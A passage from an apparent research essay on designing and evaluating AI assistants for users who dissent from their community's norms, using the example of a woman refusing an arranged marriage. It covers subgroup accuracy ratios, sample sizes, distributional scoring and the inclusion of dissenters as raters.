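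The paper did not test the method on dissenters either, but its idea could help them. The woman may obey her father at dinner, pray with her mother and firmly refuse the marriage in a chat. An assistant that expected her behavior to vary this way wouldn't take her obedience at dinner as a sign that she was wavering. The same idea could equally lead a system to assign her the family's values, by putting her in a "daughter" state whenever she mentioned her parents and giving that state the norm of obedience. The system might also treat her refusal as a passing state.

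Harry and Feng recognize that someone has to decide which identities a person can have and what makes each one active. Their own specification took four versions to pass their internal checks. When an assistant gives advice, it seems safer to let its predictions about the woman's behaviour vary with the situation but take her values from what she says.

### Scores for people who don't fit the average

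An evaluation that reports one average can favour the assistant that serves dissenters worse. Suppose two assistants each advise 950 typical members of a community and 50 dissenters, and researchers count how often the advice fits what the user wants. Typical members make up 95% of the users counted, so slightly better advice to them can outweigh much worse advice to dissenters.

| Assistant | Typical members (%) | Dissenters (%) | Everyone (%) |
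|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 20 | 92.2 |
| B | 92 | 80 | 91.4 |

Assistant A has the better overall score, although it fails four out of five dissenters. Researchers could adapt the parity measure from the debate study and divide accuracy for dissenters by accuracy for typical members. The ratio is 0.21 for A and 0.87 for B. Researchers would also have to report the accuracies themselves, because an assistant could reach parity by being equally inaccurate for both groups.

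Fifty dissenters are too few for a precise score, because at 80 percent accuracy the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 250 dissenters. Researchers would have to sample around 5,000 members at random to find that many, so they would do better to recruit dissenters deliberately. They should also classify people separately for each norm, because the woman in Birmingham may be typical on prayer and dissent only on marriage.

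A useful test would vary whether her request mentions her family's religion and whether she wants to refuse or accept the match. Mentioning religion should change facts in the answer, such as which relatives to speak to first, but only her preference should change its aim. The versions in which she wants to accept matter because an assistant could otherwise pass by treating every Muslim woman as someone who needs rescuing.

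Questions about what a community believes need a different kind of score. If the benchmark records only the majority answer, a model gets full marks for claiming that everyone agrees. Researchers can instead compare the real shares $p_k$ of people who hold each view with the shares $q_k$ that the model gives:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

Suppose 70 percent of members think a daughter may refuse any match, 20 percent think she needs a good reason, and 10 percent think she must obey. A model that assigns everyone the first view has a distance of 0.3 from the actual distribution, while one that estimates 65, 25 and 10 percent has a distance of 0.05. Both models identify the majority view correctly. Some people hide dissent from interviewers, so researchers should collect the answers anonymously.

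Dissenters should also help judge the answers. Suppose nine typical members rate an answer 7 out of 7, and a woman who refused an arranged marriage rates it 1 because it tells the user to confront her father before securing her passport. The median is 7, so the answer would pass under the rule Guo and Wolfe used. Researchers should report her rating separately and read her reasons. They would also need several kinds of dissenter, since someone who has cut off her parents may want different advice from someone who sees them every Sunday. A list of people who secretly reject their family's norms would be dangerous if it leaked, so recruiters should avoid keeping names.

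### What the designs cost

Few people would want to use an assistant that applied all five designs in every answer. The woman needs something to say at dinner tonight, but she might first have to answer questions about her faith, her parents and her safety, read about four schools of law and check a list of assumptions. The assistant should give her a sentence or two that she can use and add the rest only where it would change what she does. Asking one question can also shorten the answer. If she says her father is worried about what his brother will think, she doesn't need the paragraph on Islamic law.

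Describing a range of views becomes misleading when a community is nearly unanimous. If 97 percent of members hold one view, an answer with a paragraph for each side implies an even split. Some readers would see this as an attempt to change the community, and a dissenter could badly overestimate how much support she has. The assistant should give the proportion if it knows it, and otherwise say that one view is rare. It can still explain the rare view at length if the user asked about it.

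Even if many Muslims agree with the woman, every relative at dinner may expect her to accept. She needs to know that her family's school of law supports her, that this may not matter to her father, and whom she could stay with if he tells her to leave.
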